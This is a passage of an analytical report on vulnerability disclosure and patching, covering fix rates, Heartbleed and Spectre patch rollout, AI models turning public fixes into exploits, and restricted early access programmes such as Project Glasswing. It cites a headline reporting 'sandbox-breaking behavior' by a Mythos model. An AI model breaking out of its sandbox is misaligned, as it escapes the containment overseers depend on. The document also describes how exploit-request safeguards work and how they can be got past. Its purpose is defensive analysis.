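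On 3 November, six reports were past their deadline without a fix, and five of them were about Google's own Pixel phones or Android. Two of the Pixel reports were 231 days old, a longer wait than for the processor flaws. Public deadlines evidently don't always work, even within the company that sets them.

### Long embargoes and bad fixes

A vendor can meet a deadline with a fix that doesn't work. Lbath and colleagues cite an older study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% did not fully remove the vulnerability. Project Zero has also seen several first fixes that were incomplete or introduced another flaw.

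The processor flaws had one of the longest embargoes on record, but the fixes still caused many problems. Intel's new microcode made computers unstable. Some Lenovo machines running SUSE Linux could stop working, and Dell reported unpredictable behaviour on its systems. The worst case in Manion's list is Microsoft's first Meltdown update for Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008, which let any user read the kernel's memory and take complete control of the computer. Meltdown only let an attacker read memory, so for a time the patched machines had a more serious hole than the unpatched ones.

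Manion blamed the complexity of the flaws and, in some cases, a lack of lead time. The second explanation doesn't fit the microcode, because Intel had known about the flaws since June and had more time than almost anyone. More likely, secrecy limited testing of the microcode outside Intel, much as it had limited review of Linux's Spectre patches, and more time doesn't solve that problem.

Even the fixes that worked slowed busy servers significantly, because processors had to spend time clearing the traces that the attacks relied on. Manion warned that some owners might have to buy more machines to maintain performance. He also advised that individual users might not gain much security from the updates, and that operators of industrial control systems should not install them without significant testing. Judging vendors by whether they meet deadlines therefore counts some fixes as successes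 even though certain owners had good reason to postpone installing them.

### Thousands of flaws at once

The usual deadlines suit a finder who sends a vendor a few flaws at a time. Anthropic has been sending open-source maintainers thousands of flaws found with Claude Mythos Preview and its other models. Mythos Preview is restricted, but an Anthropic programme gives selected defenders early access to it. A progress update on the programme from 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that maintainers had fixed 75 (14%) of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws disclosed to them.

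Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number: most of the flaws were still early in their 90 days, some maintainers had fixed bugs without announcing it, and the people who handle security reports were already overloaded.

By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws of all severities in 281 projects, and 97 had been fixed (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, it had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and maintainers had fixed 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The share fixed had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of disclosed flaws without a known fix had tripled from 1,499 to 4,458.

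By 20 August, the 90-day window had closed for every flaw disclosed by May, so it no longer explains why flaws in that group remain unfixed. Even if all 629 fixes belonged to that group, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of it after more than five months. This upper limit is rough, because counting unannounced fixes would raise it. Excluding the duplicates that Anthropic later removed from its totals, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains, would raise it too. Even so, overload looks like the main reason these flaws remain unfixed.

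The count of fixes can also be too high. The security company VulnCheck checked Anthropic's public ledger and found several cases in which a patch seemed to predate the report. Either the maintainers already knew about the bug, or someone else had found it first. Anthropic's definition now includes only patches that came after the report, but some of those may also have had another cause.

Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the reports, or 71%, so contact with them doesn't seem to be the obstacle. There are too few people to do the work, and this shortage affects Anthropic as well. Its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those as real. Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits how many flaws it can report.

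In May, Anthropic wrote that a severe bug found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only patched bugs, so it probably understates how long severe bugs take. At two weeks each, a maintainer who handles one severe bug at a time can fix six in 90 days. If ten arrive together, four will miss the deadline.

At this scale, it also becomes harder to enforce a deadline by publishing flaws that are still unfixed. Google argues that publishing an unfixed flaw barely helps attackers, because there are few such flaws and turning one into a working attack takes a lot of skilled work. Project Zero had published 95 of them by July 2025. If Anthropic had published every flaw from May that was still unfixed when its 90 days ended, it might have published ten times as many within a few months. AI models that write exploits in hours also greatly reduce the skilled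 work needed.

Anthropic's policy lets it adjust deadlines in exceptional circumstances, and waiting is probably the better choice for most of these flaws. Most of the maintainers are willing to fix them but short of time, so the threat of publication would do little to speed up the work.

### Careful selection and bulk reporting

Other programmes have had very different results. Lbath and colleagues compared the share of each programme's reports that led to a fix. OSS-Fuzz and syzbot are automated services, older than today's AI tools, that feed programs unexpected inputs to trigger failures. OSS-Fuzz tests many open-source projects as part of their normal workflow, and syzbot tests the Linux kernel. Google's Big Sleep, FuzzingBrain and XBOW are AI systems that search for flaws. The security firm Trail of Bits runs Patch the Planet.

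| Programme | Period | How it reports | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep | to October 2026 | selected reports | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Project Zero | 2019–2021 | selected reports | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz | to 2021, within 90 days | built into the project's workflow | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| FuzzingBrain | to February 2026 | selected reports | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot | 2019–2023, within 90 days | bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
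| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm | to November 2026 | bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | to November 2026 | bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| XBOW | to June 2025 | bulk | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | to November 2026 | bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Anthropic's dashboard for 2 November shows the same total but a slightly different split, with 1,862 reports sent through firms and 3,225 sent directly. The difference of nine reports does not change the percentages.

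These shares are not strictly comparable, as Lbath and colleagues warn. The OSS-Fuzz and syzbot figures count only fixes within 90 days, while the others count all fixes up to a cutoff date. By then, vendors had had years to fix the bugs in Project Zero's reports from 2019, but only days to fix some of Anthropic's. The programmes also tested different software and reported bugs of different severity. Some of Anthropic's direct reports may be false alarms, with no bug to fix.

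Even so, syzbot's 26% shows that, before any language model was involved, kernel developers left most of a large stream of automated reports unfixed for at least 90 days. A large number of reports doesn't by itself prevent fixes, since OSS-Fuzz handled nearly three times as many and got 71% of them fixed within 90 days. Projects choose to join OSS-Fuzz, so their developers may be more interested in its reports and better prepared for them.

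The gap between Anthropic's two groups is also hard to explain by time. By 22 May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 reports directly and, by subtraction, 467 through firms. Maintainers have generally had longer to act on the direct reports, yet they have fixed a far smaller share of them. The firms check that each bug is real and write a detailed report, which saves the maintainer work. But they also concentrate on the most severe flaws, which maintainers would probably fix first anyway, so the difference between 25% and 5% overstates the effect of the checking.

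Companies that search their own code avoid much of this. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses that uses a publicly available model, customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Over several months, open-source maintainers patched 97 of the vulnerabilities Anthropic sent them. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, without needing a volunteer's help or a disclosure process. This is plausible, but Anthropic didn't publish how many flaws the tool found or how serious they were, so nobody can compare the share of flaws each group patched. Lbath and colleagues also found that three large vendors shipped many times more fixes after scanning their own products than they had before.

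### Maintainers who ask for fewer reports

By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. They were already dealing with many poor AI-written reports from other people. In 2025, only about 5% of the reports sent to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, were valid. At wolfSSL, an encryption library that Anthropic has scanned, the confirmed share was 97%. But a maintainer has to read a report to know whether it is valid, and a valid one takes more work because someone then has to write a fix.

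Anthropic's policy is to try to agree on a sustainable pace with a project's maintainers before sending them a large batch of findings. Flaws under active attack are exempt. The policy keeps maintainers from facing dozens of deadlines they can't meet. But each deadline starts only when Anthropic sends the report, so holding a report back postpones the deadline, and someone else may find the same flaw in the meantime. In May, Anthropic had yet to report 827 confirmed severe flaws.

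Supplying a fix with the report may help more than slowing down. Maintainers accepted 69% of the patches that Patch the Planet offered but had fixed only 24% of the flaws it reported. The programme may have written patches mainly for the easier bugs, so the gap doesn't measure how much a ready patch helps. Someone also has to check the patches, because in one benchmark a language model working alone introduced new vulnerabilities while fixing old ones. For this reason, Lbath and colleagues recommend that funders pay for reviewing and writing patches before they pay to find more bugs. Anthropic has begun to support such work through Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation that will help maintainers sort through their bug reports.

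## From a released fix to protected machines

A released fix protects nobody until someone installs it, and several people may have to act first. Suppose a hospital's web server used OpenSSL in April 2014. The OpenSSL project published corrected code on 7 April. The developers of the hospital's Linux distribution then had to build that code into a package and publish it. The hospital's staff or its hosting company had to install the package. They also had to restart the web server, because a running program keeps using the copy of a library that it loaded when it started. If the hospital also owned a firewall that used OpenSSL, its staff had to wait for the manufacturer to supply new firmware, the software built into a device.

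Every step leaves some machines unprotected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that distributors serving 90% of the affected machines publish a package within a week, that operators install it on 80% of the machines it can reach, and that they restart 90% of those. The fix then protects 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%, of the affected machines, even though no step misses more than 20% of the machines that reach it.

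Developers who build on other people's components must also adopt the fixes to those components. Lbath and colleagues cite research in which software projects accepted 65% of the security updates that automated tools offered for their components. Only 3% of the updates broke the build, the step that turns source code into a working program, so build failures explain few of the refusals.

### Heartbleed after 7 April 2014

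*The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, is the best record of how fast operators fixed Heartbleed. The researchers began scanning two days after the flaw became public, covering the million most popular websites and random 1% samples of all public internet addresses. Their scanner sent each server an empty heartbeat message, which a correct server should ignore. A vulnerable server answered with random filler, so the scan revealed the flaw without reading any server's memory. The scanner sometimes recorded a server as safe when the test had timed out, so the counts of vulnerable machines are slightly too low. The researchers estimated that this error affected between 6.5% and 10.5% of servers.

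They had no scan from before publication, so they estimated upper and lower limits for the share of popular HTTPS (encrypted web) sites that were vulnerable at that point. In their first scan, 60% of these sites supported heartbeats, and 91% of those ran server software known to be affected, which gives an upper limit of 55%. For the lower limit, they used an earlier survey in which about 33% of sites supported newer encryption features introduced in the same OpenSSL release as heartbeats. About 73% of those sites ran affected server software, which gives 24%. Both limits are above the 17% that others estimated at the time for all trusted web servers.

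Two days after publication, 11% of the popular HTTPS sites were still vulnerable, and so were 6% of all public HTTPS servers, about two million machines. By 4 June those shares had fallen to 3.1% and 1.9%, but nearly all of the drop came before 26 April.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how many vulnerable popular sites operators had fixed. If 24% of popular sites were vulnerable at the start, operators had fixed 54% of those within two days (1 − 11/24). If 55% were vulnerable, they had fixed 80%. By June, they had fixed between 87% and 94%.

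The busiest sites did much better. At least 44 of the top hundred had been vulnerable, but only five still were 22 hours after publication, and none were a day later. Tor, a volunteer-run network for anonymous browsing, did much worse. After three days, 48% of its relays were still vulnerable, although the people who run them presumably care about security.

A few companies ran many of the servers that were still vulnerable. On 9 April, ten networks contained 57% of the vulnerable servers but under 9% of all HTTPS servers, and nine of the ten belonged to hosting or cloud companies. When several of these companies patched their machines on 22 and 23 April, the vulnerable share of all public HTTPS servers dropped from 4.6% to 2.6% in a day. The three networks with the largest numbers of vulnerable servers held 39% of the total and belonged to Minotavar Computers, ZeXoTeK IT-Services and ACCESSPEOPLE.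 Few people choosing whom to warn early would have thought of them. A scan that counts affected machines by network would be a better guide than a company's fame, although running one before publication might reveal the flaw.

Embedded devices such as printers, firewalls, network storage and security cameras explain part of the plateau. They made up 56% of the 588,686 vulnerable machines found in a full scan on 24 April, and many of them probably had no update available at the time.

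### Telling operators about their own servers

Three weeks after Heartbleed was disclosed, almost everyone who ran a web server had heard of it. Durumeric and colleagues tested whether writing to operators directly would still help. They excluded embedded devices and two large organisations that did not manage the servers in their IP address ranges, which left about 150,000 servers and 4,648 contacts for reporting abuse. They divided the contacts at random, wrote to half on 28 April with a list of vulnerable servers, and wrote to the other half on 7 May.

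After eight days, 39.5% of the group emailed first had begun to patch, compared with 26.8% of the group not yet emailed, a relative increase of 47%. Because contacts were assigned to the groups at random, publicity and ordinary maintenance cannot explain the difference. But a contact counted as having begun after fixing a single server on the list, so the experiment does not show how many machines the emails protected. Both groups eventually levelled off at about 57%, so over 40% of contacts had not fixed even one server.

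Seventeen of the operators who replied also answered a short survey. All of them already knew about Heartbleed and had tried to deal with it. They most often explained that they did not control the servers that were still vulnerable or that their own scans had missed them. The sample is small and skewed towards cooperative operators, but the answers suggest that the useful part of the email was the list of machines. Operators could make such a list during an embargo, before they know anything about the flaw, if someone told them which product to look for.

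### Stolen keys on patched servers

Installing the fix stopped Heartbleed from leaking more data, but it could not recover what an attacker had already taken. The worst loss was a server's private key, the secret number it uses to prove its identity. A site that might have lost its key had to create a new one and get a new certificate, the file that ties a key to a website's name. It also had to ask the issuer to revoke the old certificate so that browsers would stop trusting it. Otherwise, a thief with the old key could keep impersonating the site.

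Few operators did all of this. In the month after publication, operators patched 73% of the servers that had been vulnerable on 9 April, but only 10.1% of the vulnerable popular sites replaced their certificates. Of the sites that did, 14% reused the same private key, which made the replacement useless, and only 19% revoked the old certificate. Together, these rates mean that under 9% of the vulnerable popular sites got a new key, and about 2% both replaced and revoked their certificates.

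This group included only slow sites, those that had not installed the fix within two days. Among all the popular HTTPS sites, including those that had never been vulnerable, 23% replaced their certificates between 9 and 30 April and 4% revoked them. Many careful operators had probably replaced theirs before the scans began.

An earlier case suggests why so many operators stopped after patching. In 2008 researchers discovered that Debian's version of OpenSSL had been producing keys from such a small range that attackers could list them all. Every affected key was certainly unsafe, whereas with Heartbleed a key was unsafe only if an attacker had obtained it before the fix. Durumeric and colleagues compared their data with daily scans from 2008 and found that operators patched Heartbleed faster than they had dealt with the Debian keys, but replaced certificates more slowly. They suspected that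 operators skipped replacing certificates because they weren't sure their keys had been stolen.

Revocation was also expensive. After Cloudflare revoked all its customers' certificates, the list of revoked certificates that the issuer had to distribute grew from 2 kilobytes to 4.7 megabytes. Cloudflare estimated that the extra traffic cost about $400,000 a month. StartCom, which issued certificates for free, still charged to revoke them. A count of patched servers therefore overstates how many were safe. Nobody could say by how much, because an attack through Heartbleed left no obvious trace on the server.

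### Two updates for one processor

An outside scan of this kind could not measure how many machines were protected against Spectre and Meltdown, because the microcode version a processor is running is not visible over the internet. Owners generally needed new microcode as well as the operating system update. The chipmaker often had to send the microcode to the computer's manufacturer, which then released it as a firmware update, and many people never install those.

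The companies' statements from January 2018, such as Microsoft's count of Windows editions with a fix, do not show what share of machines had both the operating system update and the microcode update. Even good separate figures for the two updates would leave a wide range of possible values for that share. If 80% of machines had the operating system update and 50% had the microcode, the share with both could be from 30% to 50%.

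Coverage figures for the processor updates are missing, and the Heartbleed figures are a poor substitute. Updating one package and restarting fixed a web server, while the processor updates came in two parts, slowed some machines, and in Intel's case made some unstable. Their coverage probably rose more slowly, and some of the delay was sensible.

### How fast updates arrive

A company that runs its own service can update it without waiting for customers, which is partly why the biggest websites fixed Heartbleed within two days. Most other machines depend on an update service or their owners to install fixes.

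*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) uses the timetable of Windows Autopatch, a service that manages updates, as an example of fairly fast updating on company computers running Windows. Lbath and colleagues cite two older measurements. Nappa and colleagues (2015) studied 8.4 million vulnerable machines and compared programs that update themselves silently with programs that users update by hand. Kotzias and colleagues (2019) studied software on company computers.

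| Route | What the figure measures | Time | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most popular websites | at most five still vulnerable to Heartbleed | 22 hours | 2014 |
| Windows Autopatch | update offered to 90% of devices | 7 days, with a forced restart on day 11 | 2026 |
| Silent updates | half of vulnerable machines patched | 27 days | 2015 |
| Manual updates | half of vulnerable machines patched | 41 days | 2015 |
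| Client software in companies | 90% of machines patched | sometimes over six months | 2019 |

The rows measure different things, so they do not form a ranking. Autopatch offering an update is not the same as a machine installing it, and reaching 90% of machines always takes longer than reaching half. The figures from 2015 and 2019 are also dated, since update systems have changed. Still, even silent updates took almost four weeks to reach half of the machines. Computers that are switched off cannot download updates, and many programs, including the Firefox browser, do not apply an update until someone restarts them.

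More recently, according to Lbath and colleagues, the telecommunications company Verizon reported that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. This is a demanding standard, because an organisation that patches 99 of its 100 affected machines does not meet it. But one unpatched machine can be enough for an attacker to get in, and attackers were already using these flaws.

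### A published fix shows where the flaw was

Publishing a fix starts a race between the people who install it and the attackers who compare the fixed version with the old one to find the flaw. Security researchers call a flaw an N-day once it is public, where N is the number of days since then.

Attempts to exploit a simple flaw have long begun soon after its publication. Durumeric and colleagues searched recorded traffic from three research networks and a decoy server and found no attempt to exploit Heartbleed before it was published. The first came about 21 and a half hours afterwards. They counted attempts from almost 700 sources by the end of April, but two thirds of the attempts came from two public services for checking whether a site was vulnerable.

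Flaws that were harder to exploit used to give defenders more time. Xiao and colleagues note that the 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft's fix, and that an exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in networking equipment, became public after about two weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws.

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much time AI models save an attacker. They gave six Claude models the public fixes for 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, with no internet access and Anthropic's safeguards switched off. Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for eight of the flaws in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Opus 4.8, which is available to the public, did so for two flaws, and two older public models did so for one each.

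These times matter because Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes its source code before it releases the finished browser. The median delay between the public fix and the release was 19 days for the flaws in the test. An attacker with Mythos Preview could have had the first exploit 18 days before users could install the fix. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

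The second test used 21 flaws in the core of Windows, where the models had only the finished programs to compare. Mythos Preview turned eight of them into complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. None of the public models completed an attack. The researchers say Mythos Preview would have finished all eight before devices on the Autopatch timetable received the update.

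Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. For 13 of those, Mythos Preview could at least crash the machine on purpose, and for one rated "unlikely" it gained full control. Companies that use such ratings to decide which updates can wait may therefore be postponing some of the wrong ones.

Anthropic was testing its own product. An exploit is also only part of an attack, since a criminal still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Firefox tests ran the JavaScript engine by itself, so an attack on a real user would normally also have to get past the browser's other defences. The Windows attacks only help someone who already has an account on the machine.

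Attackers also had no general access to Mythos Preview, so an independent result with a downloadable model is more worrying. It appears in *Open-weight models*, a page collecting the research organisation Epoch AI's work on such models. In a report of 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers found that GLM 5.3, which the company Z.ai had released in August, could turn Firefox fixes into working exploits before the fixed browser came out. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The victim only has to open a link, which makes these exploits closer to a real attack than Anthropic's test of the engine alone. Lbath and colleagues add that the model used only information that was public at the time of each release.

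When a product is developed in public, an embargo can stop being useful once the fix enters the source code, well before users hear of it. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites a study of open-source software in which the median time between patch and disclosure was 36 days. During such a delay, attackers can read the fix while owners have no particular reason to install it quickly. A vendor can shorten the delay by publishing the source change and the finished update together, but outside developers then have less chance to review the fix.

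A capable model may be able to find a flaw without seeing the fix. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), a developer describes how his AI agents found a flaw before the public patch was available, when he knew only roughly what it was about. This is a single anecdote, but if it is typical, a vague early warning reveals more than it used to, and coordinators should name the affected product without hinting at the kind of mistake.

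### What a faster exploit does to the patch gap

A simple model can combine the speed of installation with the speed of attack. Suppose that half of the remaining machines get the fix every *h* days. The share still without it after *t* days is then

u(t) = 2^(−t/h)

If a working exploit appears on day *x*, the average time that a machine spends exposed to it is the area under this curve from day *x* onwards:

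E = (h / ln 2) · 2^(−x/h)

The medians from 2015 can serve as values for *h*, with an exploit after 30 days standing for the old pace and one after a single day for the new:

| Updates | Exploit on day | Machines still unpatched that day | Average exposure per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, h = 27 | 30 | 46% | 18 days |
| Silent, h = 27 | 1 | 97% | 38 days |
| Manual, h = 41 | 30 | 60% | 36 days |
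| Manual, h = 41 | 1 | 98% | 58 days |

When the exploit arrives on day 1, silent updates hardly reduce the number of machines exposed at first. They still cut each machine's exposure by about 20 days, slightly more than the 18 days when the exploit arrives later. An exploit that appears before the release adds the same number of days of exposure to every machine, however quickly its owner installs the fix. For Firefox, that could have been up to 18 days.

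Real patching curves have a different shape from the model's. Operators fixed Heartbleed much faster than the model predicts in the first two days, and their progress levelled off after about two weeks. The model therefore overstates early exposure and leaves out machines that are never patched. It also counts every exposed day as equally dangerous, although the number of attackers may jump from a few to thousands within a day.

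### Whether attacks have become faster

Public data do not clearly show that attacks now follow fixes more closely than before, as they should if anyone can produce an exploit within hours. Lbath and colleagues used the catalogue in which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists flaws once it has reliable evidence of an attack. For flaws listed within 90 days of their public record, the median time to listing was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Each year, 24% to 30% of the entries were listed by the day of the record, with no trend. Public exploit code appeared later in 2026, a median of five days after the record, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025.

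Mandiant, which Google owns, reports that the average time from a patch to the first observed attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023, and to an estimated minus seven days in 2025. The negative figure means that, on average, the first attack came before the patch. VulnCheck, by contrast, finds that the share of exploited flaws attacked on or before the day of disclosure has stayed flat.

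Both can be right, because a few extreme cases can move an average a lot without changing a share much. An older study that Lbath and colleagues cite found that zero-day attacks went on for 312 days on average before anyone disclosed the flaw. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws 20 days after the patch and a tenth 312 days before it. The average time from patch to exploitation is about minus 13 days, even though owners had 20 days to install the patches for nine of the ten flaws. Mandiant's negative figure is therefore weak evidence that prompt patching has become useless. Most of the fall in that figure came by 2023, before AI systems were finding flaws in real software.

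Mayoral-Vilches takes the most pessimistic view. He uses the Zero Day Clock, a public collection of 3,549 exploited flaws. Its median time from disclosure to exploit fell from 771 days for flaws of 2018 to 5.3 days for those of 2023 and zero for those of 2025. He concludes that vendors who issue fixes on a schedule can no longer stay ahead of attackers. His company, Alias Robotics, sells an automated defence of the kind he recommends, but he acknowledges that most of the fall came before AI agents were in use and that the median of zero partly reflects dates recorded only to the nearest day.

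The comparison between years is also skewed because newer flaws have had less time for an exploit to appear. His snapshot dates from 1 July 2026, when no flaw disclosed in 2025 was more than 546 days old, so a median of 771 days was impossible for that year. Flaws from 2018 had had more than seven years. This difference explains part of the apparent collapse. Lbath and colleagues largely avoid the problem by giving every flaw the same 90 days, though their method cannot detect a change in slower attacks.

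Mayoral-Vilches checked his result against the European Union's vulnerability database. The median there fell from 202 days for flaws from 2021 to 24 for 2022 and five for 2023, then stayed in single digits. The database is hardly a second source, as he acknowledges, because 99.8% of the entries also appear in CISA's catalogue. Still, the figures fit the finding of Lbath and colleagues better than his own conclusion suggests. Attackers were already fast by 2023, and on this measure they have not become much faster since.

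All these collections also cover only exploited flaws, which make up less than 1% of recent disclosures in the Zero Day Clock's data. An owner who could identify those flaws would have far fewer fixes to install urgently. Mayoral-Vilches argues that the usual scores no longer help with this, because attackers did not exploit the flaws rated as likely targets any sooner than others. But one of those scores estimates whether attackers will exploit a flaw at all, and testing that requires data on unexploited flaws, which these collections lack.

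Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of a speed-up since 2022. Defenders may have absorbed the larger number of flaws without slowing down, or attackers may not yet use AI on a large scale or in ways the catalogues record. The records can't distinguish between these explanations. A catalogue that counts in days would also miss a change from two days to two hours. The latest flaws in the comparison with CISA's list date from mid-July 2026. Z.ai released GLM 5.3, the model that Epoch AI tested, in August, so the flat trend covers a period before attackers could download it.

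## Early access to restricted AI models as a defensive window

Some defenders had worked with Claude Mythos Preview for months before attackers could download a model like GLM 5.3. Anthropic chose these defenders through Project Glasswing, which it announced on 7 April 2026. The programme is the closest thing so far to an embargo on a capability, and enough of its results are public to examine what the head start achieved.

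### Project Glasswing from April to November 2026

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists twelve launch partners: Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Apart from JPMorganChase, they mostly make or support products that other organisations build on. Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them.

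Many partners had been using the model for several weeks by then, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). The public had also heard of it early, because an error in Anthropic's website system exposed descriptions of the model a few days before the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world's software, and Anthropic's mythology*. This did much less harm than a leak during an embargo would, because nobody can run a model from a description of it.

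Partners could use the model for defensive work on their own code and on open-source software. A user gives it a short instruction and access to a program. The model then reads the code, identifies possible flaws, tests them and returns a report with a working exploit. Many partners later used it to write patches and check new code before release.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for running the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output. Credits suit a company with its own engineers, but a volunteer project can't use them to pay someone to review patches.

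Anthropic reported that most partners had each found hundreds of severe flaws by 22 May. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with the public model Claude Opus 4.6.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that many came from industries barely represented in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet security requirements before it got the model. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, but didn't explain how it made the estimate.

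In the same announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other company had yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic published the system card (a safety report) for two new models of the same class, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for selected organisations.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that the November versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are one underlying model with different safeguards. If someone asks Fable for a working exploit, its safeguards block the request and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. If the June pair were related in the same way, the defensive window changed in June, when anyone could start using a version of the model. Before then, an attacker would have had to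 steal the model or get into a partner's account, but afterwards they would only have had to get past the safeguards.

The US government also intervened with an export control directive that, according to Anthropic, suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The suspension had evidently ended by October, when Fable 5.1 was generally available. Defenders who depend on someone else's model can lose access to it, whereas they would keep their knowledge of an embargoed flaw.

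On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on less capable models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, all of which include the latest Mythos model. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* gives the conditions:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reported flaws can apply.
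- Red Team Access adds authorised practice attacks, and only organisations can apply.
- Specialized Access has the fewest restrictions. It is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic vets each member together with the US government. Existing Glasswing partners move into this tier.

Members of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program accept some monitoring in return for access. According to a summary on a Korean developer forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), they must agree to data retention, and Defense members must switch to phishing-resistant logins by 15 December. Anthropic can keep records of what members ask the model to do, whereas a disclosure coordinator can't see what a vendor does with an embargoed secret.

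Access therefore widened in steps:

| Date in 2026 | Who could use a Mythos model |
|---|---|
| March | many of the launch partners |
| 7 April | all launch partners and over 40 unnamed organisations |
| 2 June | about 150 more organisations, once they met the security requirements |
| 6 October | anyone accepted into one of the three tiers |
| November | business customers of Anthropic's scanning tool, Claude Security |
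| 30 November | verified US public-sector teams, on a government cloud |

Participants who joined late may get very little of the window. On 2 June Anthropic expected other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The early end of that range is 2 December. By then, a launch partner that started on 7 April would have had almost eight months of access, and a maintainer accepted on 6 October about eight weeks. Epoch AI's tests of GLM 5.3 suggest that the window may be even shorter for some kinds of attack.

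Anthropic's partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source code had added about 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were severe. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that the partners' figure came from only 33 organisations and that over 9,300 patches had come out, about 7% of the number of flaws. Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher. That estimate assumes the partners who didn't report found about as many flaws as those who did, although the heaviest users probably had the most reason to report.

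By November, the public model Opus 5.5 was not far behind the restricted Mythos 5.2 in raw ability. Anthropic tested whether its models could rediscover 1,829 published flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. On this measure, a vetted user gains more from the looser safeguards than from the stronger model. Other evidence favours Mythos more. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that version 5.2 roughly doubled the results of 5.1 on Firefox, even though earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler bugs to find.

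### OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also varies its models' cyber abilities by user. Mosk notes that in the spring both companies reserved less restricted versions of their public models for vetted security professionals. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cyber risk, the highest in its safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

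OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said paying ChatGPT users would get access over the following days to a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. It also planned to expand access and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

Under Glasswing, Anthropic's first partners had Mythos Preview for two months or more before the public could use any model of its class. OpenAI, by contrast, planned to release a restricted Astra to the public within days of giving its first customers access. Under OpenAI's plan, vetted defenders therefore have an advantage over attackers only for as long as the public model's refusals work.

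### Mosk's comparison of firms with and without access

Anthropic's totals cannot show what early access achieved, because public AI tools for finding flaws also improved in 2026. Thomas Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, tried to isolate the effect of early access by comparing firms that had Mythos Preview with firms that could not get it.

Mosk collected every flaw published in the international CVE catalogue between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 that appear only in China's national database, and assigned each to the firm whose product it affects. The firms with access are the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. Anthropic's terms bar companies controlled from China or Russia, so none of these firms could ever join. He also tried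 adding Russian firms, but the nine with usable data had only ten flaws between them, and including them did not change the result.

His method is a difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. For each firm and each month from October 2025 to September 2026, he fits

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β·A + error

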